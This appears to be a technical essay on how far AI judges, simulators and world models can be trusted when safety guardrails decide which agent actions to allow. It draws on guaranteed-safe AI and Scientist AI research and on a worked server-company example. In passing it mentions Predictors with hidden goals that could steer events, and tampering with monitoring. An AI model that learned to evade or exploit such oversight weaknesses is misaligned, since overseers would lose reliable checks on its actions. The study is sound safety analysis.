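Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company, so using models from several companies doesn't ensure independence.

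The effective number describes how precisely the judges' average error rate is known, not how likely the majority is to be right. When Hossain and colleagues gave some of the judges a shared blind spot, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though majority decisions became less reliable. Calculating it also requires trusted answers, which the company doesn't have for untried actions. For those actions, the company can measure how often its simulators agree but not how often they are wrong together.

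Collecting more judgements may not help either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that favour elaborate answers. In its model, a terse answer's apparent quality is its true quality, and an elaborate answer's apparent quality is its true quality plus the judge's bias. Adding any amount to the true quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from the bias leaves all predictions unchanged, so the comparisons cannot show how much of the apparent quality is bias. This held exactly in 48 sets of real judgements, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

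Software meant to remove the bias has to rely on an assumption about how quality relates to length, usually that they are unrelated. Xu and colleagues found that correcting for length improved results where this assumption was true and made them worse where longer answers were better. The server company has the same problem. A simulated harm rate of 2% for deletions could mean a true rate of 2% and an accurate simulator, or a true rate of 10% and a simulator that is eight points too low.

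Xu and colleagues describe two remedies. The first uses a few trusted answers to decide whether to apply the correction. With ten or more trusted answers, their test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, though they estimate only that the true failure rate is below about 6%. The second shows judges the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so any preference must come from the style.

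The company could test a simulator on two versions of the same case, changing only a directory name or a log's format in a way that can't affect the outcome. If the predicted harm changes, the simulator is responding to something irrelevant. If it doesn't change, the prediction may still be wrong, because a missing rule about databases would cause the same error in both versions.

Another option is to assume limits on a judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, and restricts those two rates to plausible intervals. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. But the intervals came from human-labelled cases, and the paper shows that wrong limits bias the result.

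Without any real labels, the data give only the simulated harm rate s, and limits on the true rate have to come from elsewhere. By the Rogan–Gladen calculation used earlier, the true rate is (s − f)/(t − f), where t is the share of harms the simulator detects and f is its false-alarm rate. If s is 2% and the company assumes that t is between 20% and 60% and f is between 0 and 1%, the true rate is between 1.7% and 10%. The upper end relies on the assumption that the simulator detects at least a fifth of all harms, which restates the factor of five.

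This algebra applies to any source of labels, including simulators of physical and social outcomes. The measured correlations don't apply so generally, and Hossain and colleagues warn against assuming that they hold for very different judges or tasks. Two physics simulators with separate code may share few programming errors but still rely on the same equations or omit the same cause of failure. Engineers can measure the simulators' shared errors using existing physical tests, though the correlation may be different under untested conditions. A simulation in which language models play a company's customers probably has shared errors more like the judges', especially if a related model then decides whether those customers were harmed.

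### Extrapolating from milder events

A company that has never had a catastrophic outage will have had many short ones. These are real outcomes, so they don't contain the simulator's errors. But using them to estimate the risk of a long outage requires an assumption about how quickly the probability falls as outages get longer.

Suppose 10% of outages last more than 10 minutes and 1% last more than 20. If every additional 10 minutes makes an outage ten times rarer, one in a million will last more than an hour. If instead every doubling of the length makes it ten times rarer, about one in 3,800 will. Both rules fit the recorded outages, but their predictions for outages of more than an hour differ by a factor of about 260. More records of 20-minute outages would not help to choose between the rules, but records of 40-minute outages would, because the predictions already differ by a factor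 of ten at that length.

Extrapolation is easier to defend when a severe event consists of milder ones that the company can test separately. Suppose data is permanently lost only if a deletion hits live data, which happens in one case in 100, and the backup then fails to restore, which happens one time in 50. If the two failures are independent, the risk is one in 5,000. The company can test restores on a spare machine as often as it likes. But if the same command can also delete the backup, the failures are not independent, and the risk could be close to one in 100. The tests should therefore reproduce the conditions after the first failure. The calculation also covers only the ways of losing data that someone has thought of.

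### Using simulation without quoting its probabilities

Simulation is still useful for finding failures in actions that nobody can try, because people can check a simulated failure without trusting the simulator's probabilities. If a simulated database stops when its log directory disappears, an engineer can read the real database's configuration and see whether it writes to that directory. A confirmed failure is a good reason to refuse the action, whether it appeared in one simulated run out of ten or one out of a thousand. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, since the simulator may lack the rule that would have caused one.

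A simulation can also rank options correctly when its absolute numbers are wrong. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove that, with enough data, an AI judge that gives yes-or-no scores ranks candidates correctly if it does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every candidate. In the notation above, the simulated rate is f + (t − f) × (true rate), which rises with the true rate whenever t is larger than f. With three or more score levels, the true ranking can be impossible to recover, even by adding or averaging judges. A company that ranks actions by severity on a five-point scale therefore has less assurance that its ranking is correct than one that asks only whether harm occurs.

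Simulated harm rates can rank options wrongly when the simulator's error rates differ between them. Suppose one way of freeing disk space causes harm 5% of the time and the simulator detects 60% of those harms, while another causes harm 8% of the time and the simulator detects 20%. With no false alarms, the simulated rates are 3% and 1.6%, so the more dangerous option looks safer. Rankings are most trustworthy among options that would fail in similar ways, such as two schedules for the same upgrade.

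The argument against quoting the simulator's probabilities is that a guardrail compares them with a threshold, so their absolute size matters. A simulated risk of 0.8% is below a 1% threshold, but if the simulator could be wrong by up to a factor of five, the real risk could be as high as 4%. If the company accepts that limit on the error, it should allow an untried action only when the simulated risk is 0.2% or less. If it can't defend any limit, it can't use the simulated probability to justify allowing the action.

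## Stating and reviewing a calibration claim in a safety argument

A limit of 0.2% on simulated risk protects the servers only if the simulator is wrong by no more than a factor of five. Someone other than the developer must be able to check this claim, especially when the potential harm is greater than the loss of a database. Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI would both use a world model's probabilities to decide what a powerful AI system may do, so both need a calibration claim.

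### The world model in guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from three parts. The world model predicts how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model", or a bound on the probability that it does.

For the server company, the specification might be "no outage longer than ten minutes", and the verifier might prove that the risk of a violation is below 1% under the world model. If the model omits a database's dependence on its log directory, the proof is still valid, but the real database stops when the agent deletes that directory.

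Calibration is part of the requirement that the world model cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues consider, among other models, a learned generator of causal theories, which developers would test by checking whether it gives enough credence to theories from the scientific literature. They give a higher rank to a model that human experts have fully audited. Both checks use knowledge from outside the model, but they compare the model with what people believe, not with outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to audit or monitor the model while the system runs, which would let them compare its predictions with real events.

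Some of the training data would come from the system itself. In one proposal, a neural network could guide an algorithm that samples theories, then train on those samples. This can bring the network closer to the right distribution over theories given the available data, but it adds no observations.

### The world model in Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a research plan for Scientist AI, a system meant to answer questions without goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories that explain observations, and an inference machine combines the theories into a probability for each answer. In the long-term plan, developers would train the inference machine on synthetic data from the world model. The plan defines a correct probability as one that is correct "according to the world model". Developers can use such data to find errors in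 how the inference machine represents the theories, as in the earlier example of a network approximating a failure model, but not to find errors in the theories themselves.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. The target is a Bayesian posterior, obtained by updating a prior over causal models on a fixed dataset. The dataset separates measurements from claims, so it can record that a forum post said deleting the directory is safe without recording that deleting it is safe. Whether the claim is true becomes an unobserved variable, and the Predictor supplies its value during training. These values are self-generated labels, but the real records constrain them because the unobserved statements have to explain those records.

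The main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of harm even behind a guardrail. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, taken at the level of loss where that share is largest. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the paper argues that both should be small.

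The definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior's probabilities instead of the real ones, so if the posterior misses a hazard, a Predictor that lets it through doesn't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data.

One of their examples shows why this exclusion matters. A chatbot harms 100 users, and harming each one takes 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, a figure they offer only for scale. But if the data contained no evidence that a certain kind of reply harms vulnerable users, that one gap could cause all 10,000 errors. The theorem addresses hidden goals in the Predictor and does not cover gaps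 in what it can learn from its data.

The argument also depends on the guardrail working over a whole deployment, which Bengio and colleagues say must be "checked or assumed". Their guardrail measures how much releasing one answer raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.005, too little to trigger the guardrail, and the increases add up to 5. The odds are then multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, so a background risk of one in 10,000 becomes about 1.5%.

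LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, announced this work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The announcement describes a formal case that depends on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and it mentions experiments to test those assumptions. It also quotes a LawZero director's promise that Scientist AI will judge more accurately whether other systems' actions may cause harm. Because this promise is about real outcomes, only evidence from real outcomes can support it.

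Some of those outcomes will never occur, as with the server company's refused actions. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system withholds an answer about making a toxin because the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause harm.

The 2026 design forbids developers from using outcomes that arrive after release to choose between versions of the current Predictor, because this could reward a Predictor for steering events. Developers can only add those outcomes to the dataset for a later training run. Before release, they can still test calibration on held-out past outcomes, since the design permits fixed evaluation sets.

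### How far a proof about a model transfers

A proof about a world model applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the stronger objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

They reply that the calculation can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.001%, and by the 3/n rule the company would need about 300,000 real steps without a modelling error to support that value of ε. The formula handles the uncertainty correctly, but the value of ε has to come from outside the model.

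They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, but the model in a given safety argument may not be one of them. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to want a world model, because reviewers can test a written assumption, but writing an assumption down is not evidence that it is true.

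The most developed reply is to keep many hypotheses and act on the most cautious plausible one. In their 2024 work, Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound on harm. Suppose the company's data leave three theories about deleting a log directory:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Services recreate the directory | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some services stop until someone restarts them | 8% | 5% |
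| The database needs the directory and stops | 2% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.7%. To get the bound, we go down the list from the most probable theory and keep each one whose probability is at least κ times the running total of probabilities, including its own. The bound is the highest risk among the theories kept. With κ = 0.05, the third theory is dropped because its probability is below the required 5%, and the bound is 5%. With κ = 0.01, it is kept, and the bound is 60%.

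Under the theorem, if κ is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true risk for any action. For δ = 5% and a true theory with a prior probability of 1%, κ must be below 0.0005. If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior probability is zero and no κ is small enough. For example, if the deletion also spreads to the backups and the real risk is 95%, the bound will never exceed 60%, however small the company makes κ.

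More data may not reveal that the true theory is missing. When it is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth across all the observations. A theory can therefore get a high posterior probability by predicting thousands of routine restarts well and still be wrong about a rare deletion.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in the simulated game described earlier, where the true theory was always one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in this game once κ exceeds about 0.001. At larger values, the bound was still above the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a 50% risk of harm, large values of κ usually gave a bound below the true risk. The good overall record came from safer actions.

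The same method offers some protection against faulty labels. One theory might be that the harm variable records actual harm, and another that it records whatever the monitoring software logs. Both predict the same data while monitoring works, so no amount of that data can distinguish them, but a small κ keeps both under consideration. If tampering with the monitoring counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can refuse an action that would switch the monitoring off.

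Keeping many theories and acting on the most pessimistic one protects the company from picking the wrong theory from its list, and more computing power brings the estimates closer to the posterior, but neither adds evidence about the world. Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the Predictor answers paraphrased questions consistently and avoids contradictions. These tests can expose faults, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Outside evidence has to come from real measurements, above all from outcomes developers kept out of training, and to a lesser extent from expert audits.

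The 2026 paper requires that any event nobody has observed follow a causal mechanism already at work in the past. That is easy to accept for the laws of physics, but for a particular database command, someone has to identify the mechanism and show that the data contain evidence about it.

### The parts of a full claim

Suppose the server company claims "99% coverage on a million simulated cases" in its safety argument. The sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points, but the figure describes coverage in the simulator, so it gives a reviewer nothing to check against a real server.

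Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* updates a set of principles for AI oversight. It ties validation to intended use, so the duty to validate applies to any type of model whose inferences move equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification. The principles require real-world validation before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation. They also require a time-stamped record of the model and simulator versions, the safety layer's decisions and any human interventions. They set no sample sizes or error limits, so a company has to choose and defend its own.

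Take the 400 refused upgrades that the company ran at random, and suppose its engineers kept them away from both the simulator and the score threshold. The prediction sets for outage length, calibrated on simulated cases, contain the true length in 388 of the 400. The company can now write a full claim:

| Part of the claim | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | Upgrades that the present agent proposed and the present guardrail refused from January to June, on machines with a fresh snapshot |
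| Source of each label | For calibration, one million outcomes from simulator version 4; for testing, outages that monitoring software recorded on real machines within 30 days |
| Number of real labels | 400, drawn at random from 10,400; 20 were harmful |
| Method and worst-case guarantee | Threshold from simulated cases, tested once on real ones; coverage is at least 95.2%, with 95% confidence |
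| Result for harmful upgrades | 11 of 20 sets contained the true length; the 95% interval is 32% to 77% |
| Assumptions that no data support | Later upgrades will resemble these; no harm appears after 30 days; monitoring misses no outages |
| End of validity | Any change to the world model, agent, guardrail or server software, and in any case after six months |

The headline figure falls from 99% to 95%. More importantly, nine of the 12 misses were harmful upgrades, which the original sentence would have left out. The 95.2% holds even if the simulator is poor, because it depends only on the 400 real outcomes and the random draw. The simulated 99% can stay in the record as a fact about simulator version 4.

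A reviewer could test a claim in this form by asking for 50 more upgrades from the same group, again chosen at random. If coverage is 95%, the chance of seven or more misses is about 1%, so that many misses would be strong evidence against the claim.

The reviewer should also check that the claim is about the quantity the safety argument uses. The guardrail compares a probability of harm with 1%, and coverage of outage lengths doesn't show that this probability is right. To check the probability, the company has to compare the model's average stated risk for these upgrades with the 5% of them that caused harm. The claim also doesn't cover deleting a production database. A claim about that action would need its own stated assumption about the simulator's error.

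The reference distribution has to include how the actions were chosen. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but safety assurance often requires knowing what happens when visibility gets worse. Suppose the company's night shift handles only simple restarts. A model calibrated on the log will correctly predict that restarts at night cause less harm. That prediction will be wrong if the agent uses it to move difficult restarts to the night.

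### Events that end a claim's validity

Zou argues that a deployed vehicle must keep checking whether the conditions of its validation still hold. The company needs to do the same for its calibration claim, because some changes that look like improvements would invalidate it.

**Engineers tune the simulator on the real test set.** Suppose they try 20 versions on the 400 test upgrades and keep the one with the highest coverage. If every version really covers 95% and their results are independent, the best will appear to cover about 97%. The chosen version may be better than the old one, but the company can't tell by how much from the same 400 upgrades. To find out, it has to freeze the simulator, draw a new random set of real trials and measure coverage again.

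**The company retrains the world model on its own outputs.** Suppose the model estimates a 1% risk of harm for a group of upgrades when the real rate is 5%. The company retrains it on 400 real outcomes, 20 of them harmful, and 10,000 self-generated ones, about 100 of them harmful. The combined harm rate is about 120 in 10,400, or 1.2%, so the real outcomes barely change the model's estimate. The rarest harms can disappear altogether, because the generated outcomes may include no examples of them.

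After retraining, the company should trace the new training records and count how many describe real events. It should also check their wording. Bengio and colleagues treat the output of an executed program as a factual observation, which is right for a record worded "simulator version 4 returned 'harmless'" but not for one worded "the deletion was harmless". The company must also recompute the nonconformity scores, because they change whenever the model does. It can use the 400 real outcomes for this, provided that neither the new model nor the people who tuned it learned from them.

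If a new agent or guardrail threshold changes the policy, the company should reweight the old outcomes where the new proposals overlap with the old ones, and run new trials for kinds of action missing from the old data.

People's behaviour can change too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the safety estimate may no longer hold, even though the car is the same. Engineers might take fewer snapshots once they trust the guardrail, so the company should track how often they take them.

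Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose an upgrade carries an 8% risk if nobody sees the forecast, but engineers take more care when the published risk q is higher, which lowers the real risk to 0.08 − 0.6q. If the company publishes 8%, the risk falls to 3.2% and the forecast looks too high. Only a forecast of 5% matches the risk after publication. Bengio and colleagues write this as a consistency condition, which requires a released prediction to stay the same when the model accounts for the release. A company that calibrated its model before engineers could see the forecasts should recheck the calibration on outcomes that occurred after engineers gained access.

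Stanford Law School warns that an error in a learned environment can spread to every system trained in it and every certification based on it. The company should therefore list the guardrails that depend on each simulator version, so that it knows which claims to suspend when someone finds a fault. Stanford Law School also asks who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. The company should name those people in the claim before deployment.
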